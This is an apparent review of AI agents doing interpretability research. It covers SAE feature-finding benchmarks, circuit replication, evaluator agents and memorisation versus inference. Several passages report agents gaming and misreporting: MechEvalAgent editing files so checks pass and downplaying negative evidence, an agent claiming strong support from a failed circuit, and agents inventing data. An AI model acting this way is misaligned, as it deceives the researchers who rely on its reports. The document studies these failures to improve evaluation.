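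Current models choose experiments better than chance, but not well. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug suppresses a certain gene in a line of cancer cells, and sixteen related experiments with hidden results. The model chose which result to see first. Random choices yielded 0.023 bits of information on average, and the best prompted model's choices, in a group that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, yielded 0.062. Choosing by explicitly calculating the expected information gain yielded 0.131 to 0.155 bits, depending on how the researchers simulated the possible results.

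That comparison favours the calculation, because Igoe and colleagues measured the bits with a belief model from Ibis0, the same family the calculation relied on. When they instead tracked how fast belief in the correct answer grew, the calculation beat Claude Opus 5 only slightly.

The same study also measured how much models changed their beliefs after seeing results. A model's weight of evidence for a result is the change in its log odds after seeing that result. For a calibrated model, this matches how much the result should change the odds. Every model without special training overreacted, changing its beliefs more than the results justified. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three quarters of the time, but their stated probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 0.5 to every question.

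### Finding one feature among 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests both skills on Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open chat model from Google. Each of the 20 tasks gives the agent a layer of the model and a concept, such as Portuguese, job postings or clinical symptoms. The agent has to find the one feature, in an SAE dictionary of 131,072, that best represents the concept. The tasks cover 17 concepts, three of which appear at two layers.

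The agent writes its own test texts and sends up to 64 at a time to a tool. The tool returns either the features that activate most strongly on them or the activations of particular features the agent names. The agent can make any number of requests within an hour. It then submits one feature, which the researchers compare with a reference feature. For the cat task, the reference came from a public list of features known to steer the model. For the other tasks, the researchers selected reference features by testing candidates on texts with and without the concept.

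Three scores measure the submitted feature. The first asks how prominent it is among all the features in the dictionary when the model reads about the concept. Let r be its average rank on those texts, where 1 is the strongest activation, and let r_E be the average rank of the reference:

rank score = 100 × 2r_E / (r + r_E).

The reference scores 100 by definition, and a more prominent feature could score up to 200.

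The second score measures selectivity. The AUROC is the probability that a text expressing the concept activates the feature more than a control text does, with ties counting as half. The controls include difficult cases, such as English sentences about Portuguese grammar:

selectivity score = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1).

The third score measures whether the feature can steer the model. The researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated questions, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer expresses the concept. Let T be the average rating, T₀ the average without steering and T_R the average when they add a random direction of the same length:

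steering score = 100 × max(0, (T − max(T₀, T_R)) / 4).

The overall score is the mean of the three. Ten agents attempted every task three times, with these average results:

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
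| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The best agents nearly matched the reference on selectivity but scored only about half as high on steering. Agents that searched more did not reliably score higher. Kimi K3 wrote an average of 39 texts per task and tested 32 features directly, while Claude Opus 5 wrote 78 texts, tested 80 features and scored almost the same. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 texts and came seventh.

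### The cat feature and the Portuguese feature

In the cat task, Claude Opus 5 found a feature, 19127, that activated at 32.92 on a sentence about a cat on a windowsill. The reference feature activated at 30.96, so an agent that stopped there would have preferred 19127. Opus then tried "Copycat killer", on which 19127 rose to 44.00 and the reference fell to 1.27. On "Catalytic converter", 19127 activated at 24.54 and the reference at zero. Opus concluded that 19127 detects the letters c-a-t and rejected it.

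A third feature activated strongly on a text about twitching whiskers and pouncing. Opus tested it on a text about purring and tortoiseshell markings, where its activation was only 5.49, compared with 45.92 for the reference feature. Opus submitted the reference feature. These experiments were all informative because the rival hypotheses implied different results.

Opus was right to reject feature 19127 but probably wrong about what it does. In the Portuguese task, which uses the same layer, Kimi K3 reported that the feature activated at 35.33 on an English text about shopping at a market and at 39.75 on the Spanish version. Neither text contains the letters c-a-t. The feature seems to respond to a wide range of text, which would also explain why it activated on "copycat" and "catalytic". Opus's two tests distinguished the animal hypothesis from the letters hypothesis, but not the letters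 hypothesis from this broader one. The mistake didn't affect the benchmark result, because Opus only had to reject the feature, but it would have mattered if the task had been to explain what the feature does.

The same model did much worse at finding a feature for Portuguese. Opus tested a candidate feature on a short text about going to a bakery, written in Portuguese, Spanish and English. This was a good test because only the language changed. The feature activated at 3.81 on the Portuguese, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English. A Portuguese feature should activate most strongly on Portuguese, so these results are strong evidence against the hypothesis, but Opus submitted the feature anyway. It scored 0.08 for rank, 41.7 for selectivity and zero for steering. Kimi K3 ran nearly the same comparison on the reference feature, measured 26.33 on Portuguese, 1.80 on Spanish and zero on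 English, and submitted it.

GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with a candidate feature for clinical symptoms. It sensibly tested the feature on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, but dismissed the resulting activation of 70.25 as negligible in its report. When the researchers steered Gemma with the feature and asked it to introduce itself, Gemma answered as a 32-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes. The feature evidently promotes the style of a medical record.

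Some agents didn't run the test they needed. Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna all submitted a supposed Portuguese feature, which activated at 33.83 on a Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings. GPT-5.6 Sol found the same feature but rejected it after a second Portuguese text, a request for a restaurant table, gave an activation of zero.

### How far agents are from the experts

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 submitted the reference feature about equally often, in 25 and 24 attempts out of 60 each, but they missed it for different reasons. Opus tested it directly and then chose another feature in 27 attempts, and saw it without testing it in 5. Sonnet tested it and then chose another in 9 attempts, and never tested it in 21, although the tool had returned it. Opus therefore saw the reference feature in at least 57 of its 60 attempts, so its main difficulty was deciding between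 candidates.

However, passing over the reference was not always a mistake. In the Portuguese task, Sol read the evidence carefully but scored close to zero on one of the benchmark's three measures. It found that the reference activated at 33.67 on an English description of the Portuguese language, more than on either of Sol's Portuguese texts. Sol instead chose a weaker feature that did not activate on the English. That feature matched the reference's perfect selectivity score and scored slightly higher on steering (88.75 against 85.00). But its average rank was 643, compared with 13 for the reference, so its rank score was 2 × 13 / (643 + 13), or about 4 out of 100.

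The comparison also favours the reference on selectivity, because Tan and colleagues used the evaluation texts to select most of the reference features, while the agents never saw those texts.

The steering gap is the largest, and Tan and colleagues take it as evidence that agents lag in causal validation. But the agents' tool only measured activations, so they had to choose a feature for steering without being able to test its effects. The low scores confirm that activations are a poor guide to those effects, but an agent that could test them might do much better.

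A feature with a high steering score can also damage the model's answers. On real estate listings, the feature that agents chose most often had a steering effect of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the reference, but 32.5% of the steered answers were broken or repetitive. Another feature, which Kimi K3 preferred, had an effect of 0.94 and broke 52.5% of the answers.

### Claims that the code does not support

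The agents in SAEScientist-Bench submitted a single number that others could check. An agent that writes a research report can misread its results in ways that are harder to notice. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an agent that looks for such errors in interpretability research. It runs on Claude Code and reads a project's plan, code and report. It then reruns the experiments and checks whether the conclusions follow from the results and hold for new data or another model.

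Bai and colleagues checked 30 projects for reproducibility and coherence. An AI agent produced 20 of them, half by replicating published work and half by answering open questions, and people wrote the other ten. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, often because of missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

In one project, an AI agent tried to replicate the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2. It measured how much of the full model's preference for the correct name remained when only the proposed circuit was active. A good circuit would keep most of it, but the result was −4.2%, meaning that the circuit on its own slightly favored the wrong name. The agent still wrote in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it remembered the published conclusion from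 its training data.

Another project claimed to have found the circuit that a model uses to recognise unanswerable questions, but disabling that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. A third reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that its code had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent got a more favourable 0.72 on the full dataset, but readers of the report alone could not have known that the result depended on the choice of examples.

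Human reviewers used the same checklists as MechEvalAgent and took 2.2 hours per project on average. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. Some of the 51 may be false alarms, because Bai and colleagues counted a check as failed if MechEvalAgent failed it in any of three runs. But the reviewers, who also co-wrote the paper, rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5. When the researchers stopped MechEvalAgent from running code, its agreement with the reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%.

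In one of the 20 failures that only people found, an agent claimed that a neuron had an average effect of +0.13 across several multilingual tasks, but the figure came from the translation task alone.

MechEvalAgent also had some of the faults it was meant to detect. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files so that a check would pass, or played down negative evidence when the instructions were vague. The researchers had to restrict its access to the files. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) described earlier work on the same system and said that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator. He also described a research agent whose "validation" never ran the model and only checked whether a component was among those the agent had already chosen.

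### Better tools or better judgement

Researchers disagree about what would help most. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes several months of work with agents in *You and Your Research Agent* (2025). Its "single biggest lesson" was to give agents direct access to a notebook, which runs code in small pieces and keeps everything in memory between them. An agent working with ordinary scripts may wait several minutes for a large model to load, hit a trivial error and have to start again. In a notebook, it can fix the error and rerun one piece. This matters for interpretability in particular, since GPT-5.4's good test plans for HyVE often failed because the code crashed.

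Goodfire found that its agents showed poor judgement even when they had tools, and that they were biased towards optimism. An agent that could not download a dataset might invent data that showed the expected trend. Agents described a mediocre F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", and accepted an accuracy of 100% where an experienced researcher would have suspected a bug. Goodfire had some success using a second agent to criticise the first, and expected many of these habits to fade as models improved.

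The strongest case for judgement comes from Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science, using three models and two scaffolds (the software that prompts a model and passes its requests to the tools). The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The agent ignored some of the evidence it had collected in 68% of the runs they examined, and it revised a belief because of a contradictory result in only 26%.

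These numbers are weaker evidence against tools than they appear. Every agent had the same tools, and the two scaffolds differed mainly in how the model formatted its requests, so the study could not have detected the benefit of better tools. It also tested only GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are all well behind the current best models.

Newer models still have trouble acting on evidence. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed the evidence for the expected answer from biological datasets. Agents running Claude models noticed that it was missing but still gave answers that earned 77% of the original credit. When the researchers reversed the evidence, agents often kept the old answer, mostly without mentioning any conflict.

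An agent that reads results this way gains little from a tool that only produces more results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an agent various tools for finding hidden behaviours in language models, and found that tools that produced useful evidence when used alone often failed to help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used them, and sometimes it could not tell signal from noise or turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise reports no clear gains for interpretability agents from activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

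Tools that take over part of the judgement have a better record. The information-gain calculation, for example, improved the choice of experiments in both Zendo and biology. In the biology study, the researchers also trained a model to give accurate probabilities. When they asked this model to pick an experiment directly, it did no better than the others. It chose well only when a program used its probabilities to calculate the expected information gain.

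*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) takes a more modest approach and requires an agent to link every change in its beliefs to recorded evidence. This rule would have made Opus write down the result for the English bakery text, but would not have guaranteed that Opus read it correctly.

Training may eventually make some of these aids unnecessary. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for asking informative questions in Twenty Questions. The model improved at the game, including on categories it had not trained on, and at questioning patients in a medical benchmark.

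Experience also seems to matter. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports a test in which 13 models predicted which changes to an AI training run would work best. When given notes from past experiments, the weakest model ranked the changes more accurately than the strongest model did without them. Goodfire similarly complains that agents lack a researcher's accumulated intuition and forget what a project has already tried.

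In SAEScientist-Bench, the two largest problems probably need different remedies. A tool for steering would address the gap in steering scores. If Grok 4.6 could keep the best-steering feature from its three attempts at each task, its average would rise from 31.47 to 46.00, closing just over half of the gap to the reference's 57.75. That is an upper limit, because it uses the final scores to pick the best features, but it shows that Grok was already finding better features than it usually submitted. The decisive number was already in the results when Opus chose its Portuguese feature and when the GPT-2 project reported strong support. A simple automatic check, such as rejecting any feature that activates more on a control than on its target, would have caught Opus's error.

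Neither a steering tool nor such a check would have corrected Opus's account of feature 19127. A program can calculate which experiment best distinguishes the animal hypothesis from the letters hypothesis, but it can't test whether the feature responds to text about a market until someone suggests that it might.

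## Agreement with published findings: experiment, memory or good guess

A replication test scores an agent by its agreement with explanations that human researchers have published. It is the obvious test for circuits in ordinary language models, which were not built from a known program that would supply the correct explanation. But an agent that agrees with a paper may have recalled the explanation from its training data or guessed it from the task, rather than inferred it from its experiments. For example, anyone who reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" can guess that some part of the network picks out the name that appears only once.

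Agreement is therefore evidence that an agent reasoned from its experiments only if memory or guessing would have been less likely to produce it. Haklay and colleagues built an interpretability agent, tested it on six published circuits and examined what its scores meant.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known of the six circuits is the one for indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model prefers the right name in 99.3% of them. Its attention heads work in three steps:

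1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads look back to the first "John" and record its position. Previous-token heads and induction heads together provide a similar signal by another route.
2. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pick up this signal and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

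The name movers copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But which name they copy depends on other heads. When the researchers disrupted the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to "John".

If the circuit works by finding the repeated name, it should also make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the other name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

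### Testing an agent on six circuits

Haklay and colleagues used these published analyses as their answer key:

| Task | Model | Example | Published groups of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | "John gave a drink to" → "Mary" | 6 |
| Indirect objects | Pythia-160M | The same | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | "from the year 1732 to the year 17" → a number above 32 | 2 |
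| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" → "O" | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | "What color is the pencil?" → "blue" | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | "Box F contains the" → "apple" | 4 |

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and studies one component at a time. It starts with example prompts, the component's layer and head number, and initial results from attention patterns and the logit lens. After each set of results, it writes two to five hypotheses and designs experiments to decide between them. It can write its own prompts, and its instructions require it to run patching experiments before concluding. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 judged the explanations against the published ones.

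In one run, the agent studied head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9), which Wang and colleagues had identified as a name mover. In a sentence where Kenneth gives something to Ryan, the head put 0.87 of its attention on "Ryan". The agent proposed, among other things, that the head attends to the recipient of a gift, to whoever is not acting, or to an early position in the sentence. It then tried other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), reversed the order of the names and added a third person.

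The agent concluded that the head identifies human recipients by attending to the person who is not acting, and that it does not respond this way to companies. The first claim is close to the published account, and the second goes beyond it. But the agent also attributed the choice of name to the head itself, when that choice depends on the S-inhibition heads. An agent that studies heads one by one can easily make this mistake. The agent also claimed that the head carries structural information rather than the name's identity, because its patching experiment had not transferred specific names. That conflicts with Wang and colleagues' copying test and with the agent's own logit-lens result, in which the head promoted the name with a probability near 1.

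Overall, the agent's agreement with the experts looked competitive. But a one-shot explainer running on the same model did about as well.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent for explaining SAE features similarly tied with a one-shot explainer, and the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.81 across features. Early findings got lost in the agent's longest runs, which reached 350,000 tokens. In several runs the agent found a correct explanation partway through and then refined it into a worse one, so more experiments don't guarantee a better final answer.

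The tie could also mean that the score doesn't capture what experiments add. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test and revise its hypotheses a key advantage, but their evaluation compares only final explanations. An agent gets no extra credit for checking that head 9.9 ignores companies if the published description doesn't mention companies. Or the experiments may have added little because the model had already learned the answer in training.

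### What the models remembered

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run experiments or use the web. Claude named the paper and listed the heads by number. For the five groups that help produce the right answer, it gave all 16 heads in the answer key and assigned them to the correct groups. Its only errors in these lists were two extra heads in the duplicate-token group, one of which is a previous-token head.

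GPT-5, the judge, recalled less. It correctly listed two of the three name movers but only one of the four S-inhibition heads, and it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. A judge that partly recalls a published finding might score an explanation higher for matching what it recalls, even when it has a reference to grade against.

None of this was obvious from the agent's work. While analysing the heads, Claude did not say that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the paper's terms. The one-shot explainer revealed its prior knowledge when it described head 9.9 as "effectively implementing a 'name mover' pattern". Both systems also made mistakes on this circuit, even though the model behind them could list nearly all of it.

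This is likely because a model recalls the list more readily when asked directly about a famous circuit than when given a set of sentences and a head number. If so, a model may have relied on memory even if its transcript shows no sign of recognition or its score is imperfect. Researchers have to ask the model directly, as Haklay and colleagues did, and even then it may not report something that influences its answers.

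Memory can also override an agent's own results. Bai and colleagues suspected this had happened to the agent that reported strong support for its failed IOI circuit. To reduce the same risk in their evaluator, they withheld each project's report from it while it reran the experiments. A separate agent then checked whether the rerun had relied on outside references.

### What a model can guess

Claude did not seem to remember the entity-tracking circuit. In the entity-tracking task, LLaMA-7B reads a list such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and must complete "Box F contains the". Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit several times. Each time Claude said it did not recognise the circuit, but it often described an algorithm broadly like the published one. In one answer, it said that early heads link each object to its box, middle heads store the link, and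 late heads look up the box in the question and copy its contents.

A model can guess this because it is a sensible way to do the task, but Claude's guess is wrong in some details. In the published account, the heads pass along the position of the correct object, and only the last group fetches the object. Claude described storing and moving the object's identity and did not mention a positional signal. It also placed the late heads in layers 8 to 11, as in GPT-2 small, whereas the published heads that fetch the object are in layers 14 to 29.

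A judge looking for the general idea would probably give this guess some credit. A stricter judge could check the part that is hard to guess, which here is the use of positions. Khan and colleagues saw a clearer case of guessing when Claude Code worked out four tasks from their examples without loading the network.

Knowledge of one circuit also helps in guessing others. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that models in EleutherAI's open Pythia family, with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, identify indirect objects by much the same algorithm as GPT-2 small. An agent that can reproduce the findings of the GPT-2 paper from memory could therefore explain most of the Pythia circuit, even if its training data included nothing about that circuit.

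An agent that correctly described two differences between the Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small circuits would provide better evidence of inference than one that found the name movers. First, Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit and relies on induction heads instead. Second, the circuits differ in the effect of their copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that has already appeared. In GPT-2 small these heads mostly lower the right name's score, but Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they help by lowering the wrong name's score.

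### When the published label is doubtful

A replication test counts every disagreement with the paper as an error by the agent, but sometimes the published label is inaccurate. In Pythia-160M's circuit, one head, 2.6, is labelled a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

The label may still be partly right. Tigges and colleagues included a head in their analysis if it scored above 10% on a test of the relevant behaviour and if disabling it hurt performance on the task. A head can pass both tests while doing something else most of the time. An agent that describes what the head usually does would then disagree with the label, which describes the head's role in this circuit, though both would be at least partly right.

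The entity-tracking circuit has a larger problem of this kind. The published circuit includes 40 heads labelled as value fetchers, which should attend to the object in the right box and copy it. Haklay and colleagues noticed that the explanations from their two systems disagreed with this label for some heads, so they tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 heads attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. Head 15.5 fits the label very well. It attended most to the correct object in 90% of the examples, and the logit lens never ranked a wrong object first. Head 24.5 did so in only 17% of the examples, and the logit lens ranked a wrong object first in 66%.

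A low attention figure alone does not refute the label, because a head can attend mostly to an uninformative token and still copy a little from the right object. The logit-lens result for head 24.5 is harder to reconcile with the label. When the researchers patched in that head's activation from another prompt, the probability of the correct object rose by at least 1% in 18% of the examples, so the head sometimes seems to make the right answer less likely.

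The agent and the one-shot explainer drew attention to doubtful labels through their disagreements, and people then ran the tests that established these results. Flagging doubtful labels is still useful, but a replication test lowers an agent's score for it.

Even careful papers leave gaps. Wang and colleagues say they skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time, and did not investigate how the induction heads produce their positional signal. The circuit's backup heads are also only partly understood. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. They labelled eight of the heads that compensated "backup name movers", but only four closely resembled ordinary name movers before the intervention. One of the eight seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Haklay and colleagues' answer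 key omits the backup heads.

### Shuffling the evidence

To find out how much their systems relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results that the tools returned. They took each result, shuffled a copy of it and mixed the two:

shown result = (1 − α) · original + α · shuffled.

In the shuffled copy, attention weights belong to randomly chosen positions and logit lens probabilities belong to randomly chosen tokens. The agent sees the real results at α = 0 and only shuffled ones at α = 1. The researchers ran both systems on the IOI circuit three times at each of seven levels of α.

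Accuracy hardly fell up to α = 0.7, then dropped substantially for both systems. If each shuffle is independent, an agent could still find the pattern at α = 0.7 by comparing several sentences. In the sentence where head 9.9 puts 0.87 of its attention on "Ryan", the name keeps 0.3 × 0.87, or about 0.26, while a random word receives 0.7 × 0.87, or about 0.61. The random word looks more important in that sentence, but a different word receives the large weight each time, whereas the recipient's name always keeps about 0.26. At α = 0.9 the name keeps only about 0.09, which is much easier to miss.

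The system may therefore have coped with moderate noise by reasoning well, or it may have filled the gaps from memory. Haklay and colleagues accept that their results fit both explanations.

The drop at high noise rules out the simplest kind of recall, in which Claude recites the paper whatever the tools return, but not recall that starts from evidence. If Claude noticed that a head attends to the name that is not repeated, recognised it as a name mover and filled in the rest from the paper, its accuracy would also fall once noise hid the pattern. Guessing could produce the same drop, since a model could use one clear result to choose among a few plausible roles.

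A more direct test would be to mislabel the heads. The agent's prompt gives the layer and head number, so researchers could present the results for an S-inhibition head under a name mover's number. An agent following the evidence would describe an S-inhibition head, while one following its memory would describe a name mover. Researchers could also add the same noise to a circuit that nobody has published. If accuracy there began to fall at a much lower α, that would suggest memory had helped with the IOI circuit.

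### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published explanation. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output.

An attention head has two sets of weights that the researchers exchange separately. The KQ weights (for key and query) determine which positions the head attends to, and the OV weights (for output and value) determine what it writes when it attends to them. After each exchange, they compare the model's probabilities for the next token with the original ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

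dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂)).

If swapping the KQ weights gives a divergence of 0.04 and swapping the OV weights gives 0.16, the distance is ½(√0.04 + √0.16) = 0.3. The researchers calculated these distances from 40 examples per task.

They then used the silhouette score to measure how well a proposed grouping fits the distances. For one head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is

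s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A head that is much closer to its own group scores near 1, and a head that is closer to another group scores below 0. Averaging over all heads gave these results:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best run | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
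| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The published groups beat random ones on every task, so the score reflects something that human researchers found. But even the published groups score only 0.02 to 0.21, which means that heads in the same group are often far from interchangeable. The agent does better than the one-shot explainer on the two indirect-object circuits and slightly worse on the other three, so this measure does not show a clear benefit from experiments either.

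On three tasks, the agent's best run scored higher than the published grouping. This is weak evidence that the agent found a better grouping, because the researchers picked the best run by the same score. The acronym circuit has only eight heads, so assigning a few of them differently can change the score a lot.

Haklay and colleagues also checked whether runs with higher silhouette scores agreed more with the published groups. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.74 for the original IOI circuit and between 0.32 and 0.51 for three of the others, but only 0.03 for Pythia-160M. Part of the reason may be that four of the seven published groups in Pythia contain only one head, so they have no internal distances to measure.

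The measure could help a researcher choose among several runs when no answer key exists, but it doesn't test whether the explanations are right. An agent could group the three name movers together, describe them all as detectors of punctuation and still get full credit for the group. The measure also covers only attention heads. The greater-than circuit is missing from the table, and its published heads all belong to one group, leaving no second group to compare them with.

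Backup heads could also distort the measure. If other heads compensate for a damaged one, exchanging two heads will barely change the output even when they have different functions. Reciting the published IOI groups from memory would score 0.21, as much as the best run of either system. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

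### Keeping the answer out of reach

Researchers can prevent an agent from recalling the answer by testing it on a circuit that nobody has published. But someone must first analyse the circuit by hand, and the test works only until that analysis appears in training data. Circuits for the same task resemble one another across models, so the task should also be unlike any that researchers have already explained. Otherwise an agent can adapt a published account, as it could for identifying indirect objects in Pythia.

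Pythia offers an easier partial solution, since EleutherAI saved each model at 154 points in training. Tigges and colleagues found that individual heads change roles between these points while the overall algorithm stays much the same. Head 4.6 of Pythia-160M began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The answer key, which describes the finished model, lists it as an induction head. An agent studying the model after 10 billion tokens of training would therefore mislabel the head if it relied on the answer key, though it could still guess that the model has name movers somewhere.

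Researchers can also use an agent whose training data ends before the paper appeared, as Khan and colleagues did for the addition circuit in Llama-3-8B. This takes little extra work, because the analysis already exists, but it excludes the newest models, which researchers most want to test. Researchers also have to rely on the cutoff dates that developers report and prevent the agent from searching the web.

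When researchers plant a mechanism in a network, for example by building the network from a known program, an agent can't recall the answer from published work unless the mechanism copies a famous circuit. The researchers also know that the answer they grade against is correct. But planted mechanisms are usually small and simple, so they are the easiest to guess.

All of these remedies deal with memory better than with guessing. To measure guessing, researchers can give the same model the task and the list of components but no experimental results, and see which roles it gets right. They can then credit the agent's experiments only with what it explains beyond that. Haklay and colleagues' runs with fully shuffled results come close to this baseline, although misleading results may lower accuracy more than having none. The baseline would be most useful on a circuit whose mechanism differs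 from the obvious way to do the task, because a good guess would then give a different answer from a good experiment.

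## What it would mean for a model to widen the range of hypotheses

An agent that guesses well for a dollar could save a researcher days of work. But finding mechanisms that people would have missed takes more than good guesses. What an agent can find depends on which hypotheses it proposes and on what people let it state, measure and get credit for.

A hypothesis can be within an agent's range in four senses:

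- Expressible: the agent can state it in the form its answer has to take.
- Proposable: the agent suggests it with a real probability, given its prompt and evidence.
- Testable: the agent's tools can distinguish it from its rivals.
- Acceptable: the grader would mark it as correct.

An evaluation will credit an agent with a discovery only if the hypothesis is in range in all four senses, and people set limits on each.

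### Where human assumptions enter

Natural language can express a great many hypotheses. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, the study based on the game Zendo, included the rule "the majority of blocks is red". A formal language that other researchers had designed for Zendo cannot express this rule, but people and the language-model system, which both worked in English, learned it 30% to 40% of the time.

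Requiring answers in a particular form can reduce this freedom. Khan and colleagues, for example, ask HyVE for a separate role for each component. That works for an attention head that copies a name, but much less well for a mechanism spread over several components, since perhaps none of them computes anything that has a name. Schwettmann and colleagues also accept code for some functions, and code can define a quantity that English has no word for.

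Training text has the largest influence on which hypotheses a model can propose, but prompts matter too. Haklay and colleagues have their agent write a few "plausible" hypotheses in each round, which discourages strange ones. The Zendo system gives each rule a prior probability inversely proportional to its number of words. This is a reasonable way to favour simple rules, but a description's length depends on which concepts people have already named. "Responds to Portuguese" takes three words, but a property that nobody has named might take fifty. Giving the model a list of possible answers narrows the range further, so Khan and colleagues withhold their five role tags until the end.

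Standard tools make some hypotheses easier to test than others. For example, a head that passes along an object's position in a list may leave no clear sign in the logit lens, because a position is not a token.

Graders mostly accept what people have already found, most obviously in replication tests. Even when Schwettmann and colleagues built their own functions, they modelled them on phenomena researchers had already observed, such as neurons that respond to several concepts. Their numeric test is less restrictive, since an unfamiliar formula would pass if it gave nearly the right numbers.

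### Wider or merely cheaper

Let p be the probability that a single proposal contains the true mechanism. If an agent makes n independent proposals, the probability that at least one contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent proposal has a 0.1% chance of naming the true mechanism, 20 proposals will include it about 2% of the time and 3,000 proposals about 95% of the time. If the chance is zero, making more proposals doesn't help.

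Let p be the probability that a single proposal gives the true mechanism. An agent is merely cheaper than human experts if each of its proposals costs less but its p is no higher than theirs for any true mechanism. It widens the range of hypotheses if its p is appreciable for some true mechanisms that experts, given the same evidence, would practically never propose. These cases are easy to confuse because an agent that makes more attempts can appear more insightful. If experts and an agent both have p = 0.001, a team that makes 20 proposals will probably miss the mechanism, and an agent that makes 3,000 will probably find it. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by comparing agents and experts at equal numbers of proposals.

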